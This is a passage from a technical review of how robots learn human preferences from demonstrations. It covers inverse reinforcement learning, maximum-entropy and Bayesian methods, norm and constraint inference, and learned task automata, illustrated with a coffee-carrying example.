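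On a small grid that reproduced the park example, all three versions identified the goal perfectly from the first 20% to 40% of the route. A rival method that assumes efficient behaviour performed at about chance, scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. In another test, with six possible goals and 30% of the route visible, the experimenters added pointless turns to the routes. The cloned policies scored 0.84 and the rival 0.57. When the routes were perfectly efficient, the rival scored 0.87 and the cloned policies 0.79, although one of the adversarial versions scored 0.92.

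So it helps to learn a person's habits if they have them. But the robot then needs demonstrations for every goal on the list, and it cannot recognise a goal that isn't on it. Elhadad and colleagues also ran all their tests in simulation and kept the workings of each environment fixed. Keeping them fixed is a problem for the goal-based view, whose main attraction is that goals carry over to new scenes. A policy learned from walks in one neighbourhood may be little help in recognising where the same person is going in another.

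### Practising until the task succeeds

A robot can also pursue an outcome without inferring it if somebody tells it after each attempt whether it succeeded. Some developers now add this kind of training to vision-language-action models after cloning. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence add it to a descendant of the π0.5 model. They want robots to be faster and more reliable than the demonstrations, which a policy that only imitates can at best match.

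Their method, RECAP, starts with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot attempts a task, and each attempt gets a label for its outcome. A person can take over to correct a mistake, much as in DAgger. A second network, the *value function* V, learns from all the recorded attempts to predict how close the robot is to finishing. Its estimate should rise when a fold goes well and drop when the robot fumbles.

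The value function then gives each recorded action an *advantage*, which measures whether the next N steps went better than expected:

A = r_t + … + r_(t+N−1) + V(o_(t+N)) − V(o_t)

Suppose each step has a reward of −1. At one moment the value function predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 70. The advantage is −10 − 70 + 100 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the original prediction.

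RECAP reduces the advantage to a label, roughly "good" or "not good", and trains the policy on all the data with this label as an extra input. During deployment, the robot gets the "good" label and produces the kind of action that went with it in training. The policy still learns by supervised prediction, which suits flow-matching models because they don't readily provide the probability of each action, which many other reinforcement learning methods need.

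Amin and colleagues report that on some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed them and roughly halved its failures. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The developer chose the tasks and reported the results itself, but few of the goal-inference experiments come close to such long runs of real work.

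Training on success still uses the demonstrations. *ExToken* (2026), a later proposal for reinforcement training of these models, describes a weight in RECAP that balances cloning against favouring high-advantage actions. The more that weight favours high-advantage actions, the more the robot's behaviour depends on what earned a success label and how quickly.

In the coffee example, suppose the robot has gone round the laptop in half of its attempts and over it in the other half, has never spilled anything, and has a success label for every attempt. With a reward of −1 per step, the detour returns −6 and the direct route −4, so the value at the start is −5. The direct route therefore has an advantage of +1 and the detour −1, and training will push the robot towards carrying coffee over the laptop. That is an improvement if the person only wanted their coffee, but if they went round the laptop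 for a reason, the robot has unlearned the most useful part of the demonstration.

The person could mark the trips that pass over the laptop as failures, but they would first have to notice the problem, as with any other side effect that doesn't stop the coffee from arriving. Even then, one label for a whole attempt doesn't show the robot which part of the trip was wrong.

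## The case for inferring a reward over the whole course of action

A robot that gets a reward at every step, rather than a single success label, can learn which part of a trip went wrong. If it carries a cup over a laptop, for example, the penalty comes at that moment. Supporters of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) want the robot to infer such a reward from the demonstration and then plan the highest-scoring trajectory in whatever room it is in.

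The main argument for inferring a reward is that it carries over to new situations. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy for carrying coffee past a desk may be useless once the desk has moved, but a dislike of carrying coffee over electronics still applies. In their example of highway driving, repeating a driver's exact trajectory would fail because the traffic is different every time. The reward is also hard to write by hand, because even good drivers can't put numbers on how they trade speed against a safe distance, though they can demonstrate how they drive.

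### Which rewards would explain the behaviour?

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions would make a given policy the best one. In the simplest case there are finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and the learner knows the whole policy. Label the actions so that the person's choice in every state is a₁. Their policy is optimal if a₁ leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action a leads to:

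Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every s and a

Both sums run over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the return the person can expect from s′ if they carry on with the same policy. V depends on the reward in turn. If R and V are lists with one entry per state, and P₁ and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities for a₁ and a, then V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives

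(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every a

The conditions for the observed policy to be optimal are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, and any reward function that satisfies them could explain the behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore proposed choosing a reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible, which linear programming can find.

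The coffee example has the same problem. If w is now the laptop penalty, the detour is optimal for any w of at least 2, so penalties of 3 and 500 both explain it.

### Matching the person's totals

Abbeel and Ng got round this by asking for less. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a state, such as whether the cup is above the laptop:

R(s) = θ·φ(s)

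Here φ(s) is the list of feature values and θ is the list of weights. The designer supplies the features, and the robot has to learn the weights. The totals f(τ) are the sums of the feature values along a trajectory τ. If the features are "took a step" and "passed over the laptop", with weights of (−1, −w), the direct route has totals of (4, 1) and the detour has totals of (6, 0).

The expected return of a policy is then θ·μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's expected feature totals, discounted by γ. Two policies with the same totals earn the same return whatever the weights are. So the robot doesn't have to find the true weights. It only has to behave so that its totals match the person's:

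1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the person beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a small number ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, work out the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

At the end, either a designer picks a policy from the collection or the robot mixes several at random so that the totals match. Abbeel and Ng proved that the procedure stops and that the mixture's return is within ε of the person's, provided the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1. The number of demonstrations that guarantees this depends on the number of features, not the number of states. In a simulated 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, their method needed far fewer demonstrations than three methods that copied actions.

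They also tried it on a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. The program reproduced every style, including one where the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. In the inferred rewards, collisions had a weight of −0.08 for the careful driver and +0.23 for the destructive one. The evidence is informal because they had no true reward to score the results against and picked the final policies by inspection.

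The guarantee covers the robot's behaviour in the demonstrated setting but not the learned weights, which the robot would use on a new road. One of the five drivers stayed in the middle lane throughout, yet the weights learned from that driver penalised the right lane nearly twice as heavily as the left (−0.51 against −0.28). If roadworks closed the middle lane, the robot would favour the left lane over the right, although nothing in the driver's behaviour supports that preference.

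### Maximum-entropy IRL

Several different mixtures of behaviour can produce the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, break the tie by choosing the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the person's totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible. It expresses no preference between routes beyond what the features require. Where actions have predictable results, that distribution is

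P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(τ′)) over all the possible trajectories τ′. This is the Boltzmann-rational formula again, with θ·f(τ) as the value of a trajectory and β absorbed into the weights. Large weights can therefore mean that the person cares a lot or that they rarely make mistakes.

To learn θ, the program makes the demonstrations as probable as it can. The direction in which to adjust the weights turns out to be a simple difference:

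average totals in the demonstrations − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

The second term is the average that the current weights predict. If w starts at 0, the model predicts 0.88 laptop crossings per trip. If the person makes none, the program raises w and repeats the calculation. Listing every route would take too long on a large map, so the program works backwards from the end to find the probability of each action, then forwards to calculate how often each state should occur.

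Baker and colleagues' goal inference scores one action at a time, which gives different predictions from scoring whole routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a first road. A model that scores actions gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, because of where the roads divide. The maximum-entropy model scores whole routes, so it gives each a probability of one third.

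Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. The program learned a single set of weights for all trips, whatever their destination. These weights define the background cost C that Kroemer and his co-authors separate from the goal of each task. Given the start and end of a new trip, the model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route in 53% of cases. Choosing the fastest route did so in 43% of cases, and the action-by-action model in about 50%. So most of the predictive power came from knowing the destination and that drivers want to get there quickly, but the path preferences added ten percentage points, and the drivers never had to describe them.

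The simple formula works less well when outcomes depend on chance, as with a cup that might spill. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that spreading probability over whole trajectories then creates a bias towards actions with uncertain, and possibly risky, results. The usual correction, maximum causal entropy, spreads probability only over the person's choices and leaves the probabilities of chance events unchanged.

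### How much one detour shows

For the two coffee routes, the maximum-entropy formula gives

P(detour) = exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−4 − w)) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − w))

As before, this comes to 0.12 for w = 0 and 0.95 for w = 5. Maximising the probability of a single detour would push w up without limit, since a larger penalty always fits slightly better. A Bayesian robot instead starts with a probability for each value of w and updates it. If it thinks at first that w = 0 and w = 5 are equally likely, then after one detour

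P(w = 5 | detour) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89

A second detour raises this to 0.98. If the person then takes the direct route once, it falls to about 0.77, because someone with w = 5 would do that only about 5% of the time.

The robot's conclusion also depends on its initial belief. If it
 starts out believing that only one person in a hundred minds about laptops, one detour raises the probability to 7%, two raise it to 39% and three to 84%. All of these figures depend on the person making a fresh decision on each trip. Someone who takes the detour out of habit will do so every morning, and the robot will grow more certain that they mind about laptops even though the repeated detours add no new evidence.

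The size of the penalty is harder to infer. A person with w = 50 takes the detour almost every time, but is only 1.05 times as likely to take it as a person with w = 5. But if the only way round is thirty steps long, 26 more than the direct route, the first person would want the robot to go round and the second would want it to go straight over the laptop. A reward function, unlike a cloned policy, determines which route to take here, but the choice depends on w, which the short detours barely constrain.

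To estimate the penalty w, the robot needs to see detours of different lengths. When the detour takes d extra steps, P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(d − w)). This probability is 50% when d equals w, so the robot can infer w from the length at which the person takes the detour half the time. The taxi data had this variety because drivers faced thousands of different trade-offs between routes, whereas five identical trips across one office show only one detour length.

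Keeping a probability for every possible reward is easy with two candidates but very hard with millions. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple settings, while methods based on entropy had scaled to simulated robots with continuous movements.

### The features decide what the preference can be about

If f(τ) contains only features of the last state, θ·f(τ) is a preference about the outcome. If it includes features measured along the way, such as height above the table, speed or distance from a laptop, θ·f(τ) is a preference about the path. The designer who chooses the features therefore largely determines which preferences the robot can infer. The table shows how four robots interpret the same detour.

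| Features the designer supplies | What the robot can make of the detour |
|---|---|
| Where the cup ends up | Nothing, since both routes score the same |
| The same, plus the number of steps | The person likes long routes |
| The same, plus squares crossed above the laptop | The person may be avoiding the laptop |
| The same, plus squares crossed near the window | The person may be avoiding the laptop or enjoying the view |

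The second row follows from the formula. With a cost of c per step and no laptop feature, P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(2c)). This exceeds one half only if c is negative, which turns every step into a reward. The robot would then wander with the coffee even in a room that has no laptop.

Abbeel and Ng observe that a separate feature for every pair of state and action can express any Markov reward, so using features needn't restrict the reward. But then what the robot learns about one square doesn't apply to the next, and the argument from transfer no longer holds. They also show that when the features can't quite express the true reward, the loss is at most proportional to the part they miss. This is reassuring when that part is small, but in the coffee example the features omit the laptop, so the loss could be large. A Markov reward can express preferences about earlier events, such as whether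 the robot had already washed the cup, only if the state records them.

### Teaching an arm by hand

Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues at Delft University of Technology built a system that learns how people want a robot arm to carry things (*An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, 2023). They chose four features from earlier research: height above the table, distance from an obstacle, which side of the obstacle the arm passes, and speed. The robot can learn separate speed preferences for places near the obstacle and far from it.

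The robot first plans its own trajectory. The person then takes hold of the arm and guides it through the one they would prefer, and the robot adjusts its weights:

new θ = old θ + α (totals of the person's trajectory − totals of the robot's)

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. If the robot's trajectory has a total of 30 for closeness to the obstacle, the person's has 10, and α is 0.1, the weight on closeness falls by 2. This resembles the maximum-entropy update, except that the robot compares the person's trajectory with its own latest plan instead of averaging over every possible trajectory. The robot then looks for a new path that balances the learned preferences against its built-in goals of keeping the path short and avoiding collisions, then sets the speed along that path.

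Fourteen people taught a real robot arm to move tomatoes past an obstacle. In the first experiment they chose their own preferences. Some wanted the arm to slow down near the obstacle, and others wanted it to speed up. On average they spent 16.5 seconds guiding the arm before they were satisfied, and most needed no further corrections when the start, goal or obstacle moved. The system never captured the preference of one participant, who was strict about height.

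In the second experiment, all participants taught the robot the same three preferences: pass on the near side, stay far from the obstacle and keep high. They then rated the robot's trajectory against two decoys, each breaking one of these preferences, and clearly preferred the robot's. The average distance between the robot's trajectory and their own demonstrations was 14% to 20% of the distance from start to goal, compared with 23% to 39% for the decoys.

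People evidently notice how a robot carries something, and a few seconds of guidance can be enough to teach it. But the experimenters had told participants beforehand which preferences the robot could capture, so participants were in effect choosing from a list. The study also gave users no other learning method to compare. Avaei and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to design and tune the features, and that a strong preference for staying close to an object can produce a plan that briefly hits it.

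### When the right feature is missing

If someone cares about something that isn't among the robot's features, the robot still has to explain their behaviour with the features it has. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) tested this with simulated people who taught a real arm to reach a goal while keeping close to the table, avoiding a laptop or holding a cup upright. One of the methods tested, Coactive, belongs to the same family as the Delft system. When its only feature was the distance to the goal, it treated every correction as information about where the goal was, even when the person was pushing the arm away from the laptop.

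In another test, 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions about which of two trajectories they preferred. A Bayesian method called DemPref learned well when it had all three relevant features, but when one was missing, it got worse as it received more answers. More data can normally correct a robot's wrong guess, but here each new answer made the robot more confident about the wrong features.

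Mehta and Losey's alternative does without a list of features. A neural network r_θ scores the raw state, and R_θ(τ) adds up its scores along a trajectory. The program takes the person's trajectory τ, bends it at random to make nearby alternatives τ′, and trains the network to give the original a higher score by maximising

exp(R_θ(τ)) / (exp(R_θ(τ)) + exp(R_θ(τ′)))

The network has to learn, without being told, that distance from the laptop matters. When one feature was missing, this method had lower *regret* than both feature-based rivals on the laptop and upright-cup tasks, where regret is how much worse the robot's trajectory scores than the best one under the person's true reward. When the rivals had every relevant feature, however, they had useful information that the new method lacked. The new method then did no better on any of the three tasks, and it was worse than both rivals at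 keeping the cup upright.

The advantage over plain copying is also smaller than the argument from transfer might suggest. In a simulation with six demonstrations and no other feedback, behavioural cloning had lower regret than the learned reward. The reward method did better only when it received two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. In a study where 15 participants gave the reward method that same mixture, it had a statistically clear advantage over cloning on only one of three tasks, keeping the arm away from the person. In these tests the robot also knew or was told the goal position, so the reward mainly had to specify how to get there.

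The usual model of human error also doesn't cover every kind of mistake. Mehta and Losey give the example of a teacher who can't reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration stops short. Random errors tend to cancel out over many demonstrations, but the robot would learn this one and stop short too.

### Using language to choose the features

Attempts to build features automatically go back at least to *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010), which showed the resulting policies on a stretch of simulated highway not used in training. A recent approach starts from the raw state and uses a language model to pick out the parts that matter. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person.

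The state consists of 19 numbers for the position and orientation of the gripper and the positions of the objects. With only a few demonstrations, a neural network can easily latch onto the wrong ones. So each demonstration comes with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and a language model marks each number as relevant (m_j = 1) or irrelevant (m_j = 0). Training then adds a penalty to the maximum-entropy objective:

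Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

The sum runs over the 19 numbers and the states in the demonstrations. If changing an irrelevant number changes the reward, the penalty goes up, so the network learns to ignore that number. When the language model made mistakes, deleting numbers from the input instead hurt performance because it removed information the robot needed. With the penalty, the demonstrations could partly correct those mistakes.

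In simulation, a similar model without the masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 hand-guided demonstrations from two experts, the masks cut regret by 45% compared with that model. The robot only had to choose the best of a set of recorded trajectories, which is easier than planning a new one.

Instructions can be ambiguous too. If the person says only "Stay away", the language model compares their trajectory with the shortest path and suggests what they were avoiding. In a scene with three candidates, its suggestions included the right one 76% of the time. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers it marked as relevant were irrelevant.

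This method needs fewer demonstrations because it also uses what the person says. If someone carries the coffee round the laptop in silence, the method has no instruction to use. Even if they say "bring the coffee to my desk", the robot learns only the destination, which it could already see.

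## The case for inferring rules about order, permission and what to avoid

Suppose a person finishes their coffee, says "you can take that" and goes back to typing. A minute later, a robot reaches for the cup. Whether it should take the cup depends on what the person said, but the desk would look the same if they had said "leave it". If the robot took the cup anyway, its movements and the end state (a cup in the dishwasher) would be the same too.

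People sometimes want a robot to do something only after something else has happened, as in "wash the pan before you put it away" or "don't clear my desk unless I've said you may". Supporters of rule inference think the robot should infer such rules from demonstrations and follow them whatever else it is doing, instead of treating them as scores to be added up.

### A robot that needs consent

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a robot that looks after a sick person. The robot should give care only if the person wants it, but the person only occasionally signals whether they do. Between signals, the robot has to rely on the last one.

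In their simplified version, the state has three yes-or-no entries: whether the robot gave care at the previous step, whether the person is giving consent right now, and whether they are withdrawing it right now. The robot can either give care or not. The rule, in a notation called *linear temporal logic*, is

G((given → (X care) U withdrawn) ∧ (withdrawn → (¬X care) U given))

G means "at every moment", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The formula means that whenever the person gives consent, the robot provides care at every step until they withdraw consent, and whenever they withdraw it, the robot provides no care until they consent again.

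A planning program that knew the rule produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, with a 10% chance of each signal at every step. Kasenberg and his co-authors then ran a standard IRL program on the demonstrations and had a robot act on the result. In all 500 trials, the robot gave unwanted care or withheld wanted care on between 30% and 70% of the steps, about as well as it would have done by tossing a coin.

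They attribute the problem to the Markov assumption, because the state no longer contains a signal once it has passed. This is right in general, but their example is an exception. The state records whether the robot gave care at the previous step, which reveals the last signal if the robot has obeyed so far. A Markov reward could therefore penalise the robot for ignoring a signal and for changing its behaviour without one, and the best policy under that reward would follow the rule perfectly.

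The IRL program couldn't find such a reward because it scored only the six possible states, not actions. In this example the next state depends only on the robot's action and on chance, so under any reward for states alone, the same action is best everywhere. The best the robot can do is always give care or never give it, and either will be wrong about half the time. The 500 trials are therefore weaker evidence against Markov rewards than they appear to be.

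Still, a designer shouldn't rely on the loophole. If the robot misses one withdrawal, its previous action becomes misleading, and it will keep giving unwanted care until the next signal. If the state didn't record the previous action, every moment without a signal would look the same, and no Markov reward could help.

### Searching for the rule

Kasenberg and colleagues propose *norm inference*, in which the robot searches for a logical formula that explains the demonstrations. Their program uses genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate formulas. It prefers short formulas, and formulas φ for which this difference is strongly negative:

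violation of φ by the demonstrator − violation of φ by random behaviour

The violation is the smallest number of steps that must be deleted for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. The comparison with random behaviour excludes empty rules. No behaviour can break "either give care or don't", so the difference for that rule is zero.

They also tested the method when there was no rule to find, in 50 trials on a 4-by-4 grid where the demonstrator simply maximised a random reward. The program still inferred rules, and in many cases a robot that followed them earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. For the consent rule, however, they claim only that the search could find it in principle, and they expect that to take a long time.

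### Why not add consent to the state?

One objection is that the designer could add an entry to the state recording whether the person currently consents. An ordinary reward of −1 for each wrong action would then be enough.

Kasenberg and colleagues accept this but reply that somebody has to know what to add. They argue that knowing which parts of the past an unknown rule will depend on is virtually the same as knowing the rule. The designer could record everything that has happened, but then the robot would never be in the same state twice, and what it learned in one state would not apply to any other. The robot could instead learn what to record. They don't object to this, because it is what norm inference does.

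To check a formula, their program converts it into an *automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of modes that switches between them when certain events occur. The consent rule needs only two modes, "may help" and "may not help", if the robot starts in "may not help". Pairing each mode with each of the six original states gives twelve states, over which an ordinary Markov reward works. Rule inference can therefore be seen as a way of finding what the state must record about the past for such a reward to work.

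The reply is not very convincing for consent. Anyone designing a care robot would think of consent, and the designer here had already told the robot to watch for the two signals. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that their method needs such a list of relevant events, just as IRL needs a list of features. The reply is much stronger when there are many events and nobody knows which of them matter. Recording which of 20 events have happened multiplies the number of states by about a million, even without recording their order. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, might learn what to store, but people would find the network harder to inspect than a formula.

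The objection also has an odd consequence for the distinction between outcomes and paths. Suppose the state at each moment contains the whole history so far:

h_T = (s₀, a₀, …, s_T)

Any path preference U(s₀, a₀, …, s_T) can now be written as U(h_T), a score for the last state alone. "Coffee on the desk, having gone round the laptop" and "coffee on the desk, having gone over it" become two different end states. With enough history in the state, it is trivially true that people care only about outcomes, but the robot still has to work out whether the person minds which of the two end states it reaches. The distinction between outcome and path is informative only if the state has a fixed and limited meaning, such as where things are in the room.

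### What step-by-step rewards cannot rank

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked what a Markov reward can express without adding to the state. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

The smallest example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action exactly once. In a household version, a robot wipes the bathroom sink and then the kitchen counter, using a red or blue cloth each time. The person doesn't mind which cloth goes where, as long as the robot doesn't use the same one for both. The state records which surface comes next but not which cloth the robot has already used.

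Let b and k be the rewards for using a cloth in the bathroom and in the kitchen. Red then blue must beat red then red:

b(red) + k(blue) > b(red) + k(red), so k(blue) > k(red)

But blue then red must also beat blue then blue:

b(blue) + k(red) > b(blue) + k(blue), so k(red) > k(blue)

No numbers satisfy both conditions, and discounting the second reward doesn't help. The value of the blue cloth in the kitchen depends on what happened in the bathroom, and a sum of separate scores can't represent that dependence.

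Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a short proof that no Markovian reward can express this rule. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then north and east are both optimal actions in every square, so a robot that switches between them is optimal too.

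This problem arises when people accept several ways of doing a task and the choices within each way depend on one another. Suppose half the demonstrators start with a red cloth and half with a blue one, and all of them switch cloths between the bathroom and the kitchen. A robot that learns a separate score for each choice will score the two cloths equally in both rooms, so it will use the same cloth for both about half the time. If people always used red in the bathroom and blue in the kitchen, a reward that favours those choices would fit perfectly.

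It is less clear how common such tasks are in practice. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. But people don't choose what they want at random. An efficient algorithm can determine whether a suitable reward exists and produce one if so. However, a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward that works in all of them, which weakens the claim that rewards carry over to new situations.

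Using several reward functions at once would remove some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a set of reward functions can characterise any set of deterministic policies, but it gives no algorithm for checking its conditions.

### Routes that nobody takes

Some simpler rules just forbid something. People rarely demonstrate what is forbidden, so the robot has to infer it from what they avoid. If nobody took a shorter route that was available, it may have been off limits.

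Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this idea on maximum-entropy IRL. They assume that the robot already knows the ordinary reward R, such as −1 per step, and has to find a set C of forbidden states or actions. A trajectory τ that breaks none of the bans has probability

P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C)

and any other trajectory has probability zero. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(τ′)) over all the trajectories τ′ that are still allowed. Each ban removes trajectories from this sum, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The best ban is therefore the one that rules out the most probable trajectories without ruling out any that a person demonstrated.

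With no bans, the coffee detour has a probability of 12%, as before. If carrying coffee over the laptop is forbidden, the probability rises to 100%. Three detours in a row are about 590 times as likely with the ban as without it. An unused route is evidence of a ban only if people would otherwise be likely to take it. A ban on a far corner of the room would make almost no difference, because hardly anyone carrying coffee to the desk would go there anyway.

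The program starts with no bans and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the ban that most raises the probability of the demonstrations. It needs a stopping rule because banning another thing that nobody did never makes the fit worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the objective with a penalty on the size of the set of bans, and the designer has to choose the penalty's weight.

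A ban on crossing the laptop doesn't depend on history, so a Markov reward could express it as an enormous penalty. But if the only way round is thirty steps long, a robot that has inferred a penalty from a few short detours still can't tell whether to take it, while a robot that has inferred a ban always goes round. Scobee and Sastry argue that a ban is the more natural way to treat requirements such as not hitting pedestrians. For a laptop it might be excessive. The three short detours are no evidence that the person would walk thirty steps, and the robot does so because its designer chose to represent the preference as a ban.

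The method also makes no allowance for mistakes. If the person carries coffee over the laptop once in a hundred trips, the program rules out a ban on doing so. And it doesn't distinguish what people aren't allowed to do from what they can't do. In Scobee and Sastry's car example, the inferred limits might include both a speed limit and the engine's maximum acceleration.

Later researchers have tried to remove the need for a ready-made model of the world. Many of their methods let the robot explore as it learns, which can mean breaking the rules it is trying to find. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by simulating violations in a learned model. The program first learns from the demonstrations how actions change the state. It then looks for slightly different trajectories that would have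 earned more reward, and uses them as artificial examples of forbidden behaviour to train a neural network. It also applies a condition from optimisation theory: if a small change would have improved the person's path and they didn't make it, the path must be right up against a constraint at that point.

In simulated robot tasks, their method recovered constraints better and led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed data, even though those methods also had data from policies that might break the rules. But it relies heavily on the demonstrator having a reason for every missed improvement, so it would wrongly infer from the half-asleep coffee carrier that the short route is forbidden.

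More demonstrations from the same places may not help much. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) proposes that the robot choose the start and goal of the next demonstration to learn as much as possible about the constraint. In the coffee example, the robot might ask for a trip where the way round is much longer.

### Learning the order of steps

For tasks with many steps, several researchers learn an automaton directly instead of a formula. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, give the example of a tower with a red and a yellow block at the base and a green one on top. Some people place the red block first and others the yellow, but everyone places the green block last.

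Their program looks for arrangements that recur across the demonstrations, such as the red block in a particular spot, and treats them as sub-goals. It rewrites each demonstration as a sequence of sub-goals and builds an automaton with one mode for each set of sub-goals completed so far. The probability of moving from one mode to another is the share of demonstrations that made that move. If six out of nine people start with the red block, that first step has a probability of two thirds. The robot takes the most probable step at each point. This assumes that people more often do what they prefer.

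Baert and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that had to build two stacks of two blocks. From nine demonstrations, the program learned an automaton that allowed all six orders in which each stack's bottom block is placed before its top one. When the yellow block was missing, the robot switched to another permitted step instead of waiting. A robot that copied one fixed sequence would have been stuck, and one given only the final arrangement would have had to work out the order.

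This automaton could also handle the two cloths, because "bathroom wiped with the red cloth" would be a mode from which the only transition uses the blue cloth. It could not handle consent, because the program counts each sub-goal only once per demonstration and so cannot represent permission that someone gives, withdraws and gives again. The program also disallows any step that no demonstrator took at that point, even if nobody would have minded.

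Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, use a method that generalises further. It starts with a separate branch for every demonstrated sequence of events, then merges modes that seem to have similar continuations. In one test, an underwater robot had to avoid coral and visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, preferably the wreck first. From 1,000 sequences sampled from the true automaton, the program recovered the automaton's exact structure, with probabilities within 0.02 of the true values. When the experimenters moved the fish onto the robot's route to the wreck, the robot visited the fish first, as the task allowed.

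Too much merging can also erase a rule. Watanabe and colleagues prevent this for safety rules that the designer writes in advance. Their program tracks each mode's position in the rule and merges two modes only if their positions match. They prove that if none of the demonstrations breaks the rule, the finished automaton can't permit any sequence that does.

They tested this on a grid where a robot must reach a charging station, but if it has been through water, it must first dry off on a carpet. From five demonstrations and with cautious merging, the program learned both requirements in under a hundredth of a second, while an earlier method that searches for formulas had taken 95 seconds. With more aggressive merging, it learned to reach the charger but missed the drying requirement. Adding the safety rule restored that requirement, but the designers had written it into the rule. The proof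 covers only rules that somebody already knows, so it gives no assurance that the program has inferred the others correctly.

The cautious version also learned an unintended rule. In every demonstration that crossed the carpet, the robot reached the charger on the very next step, so the automaton required this. Watanabe and colleagues point out that more demonstrations can correct the rule if the demonstrator didn't mean it. But that works only if some of the new demonstrations include extra steps between the carpet and the charger, and a demonstrator who is trying to be efficient has no reason to take them.

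## The case for leaving the question open and asking the person

A recording of one coffee trip could mean that the person cared about the actions, the end state or the route, and a robot that settles on one explanation may be wrong. But the person is usually still around and can answer a question, grab the robot's arm or carry on with their own share of the work, all of which gives the robot evidence that the recording lacked. On this view, the robot should keep a probability for each explanation and update it from the person's later behaviour, rather than have the designer choose one in advance.

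Suppose the robot is in the room where the only way around the laptop is 30 steps long, and it considers a laptop penalty of 5 steps and a penalty of 50 equally likely. The direct route is 4 steps, so its total with the penalty is 9 or 54, an average of 31.5. The long route's total is always 30, so a robot that can't ask should take it. A robot that asks and gets an honest answer can take the direct route if the penalty is 5 and the long route if it is 50, which gives an average total of 19.5. Asking therefore saves the equivalent of 10.5 steps on average, so it is worth doing unless answering would bother the person more than that.

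### A game in which only one player knows the aim

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a two-player game. It described two problems with ordinary IRL. First, a robot that adopted the reward it inferred from people's behaviour in the morning would try to get coffee for itself instead of for them, though this is easy to fix. The harder problem is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Making a quick cup of coffee is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A good teacher would also show where the spare supplies are, and a good learner would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

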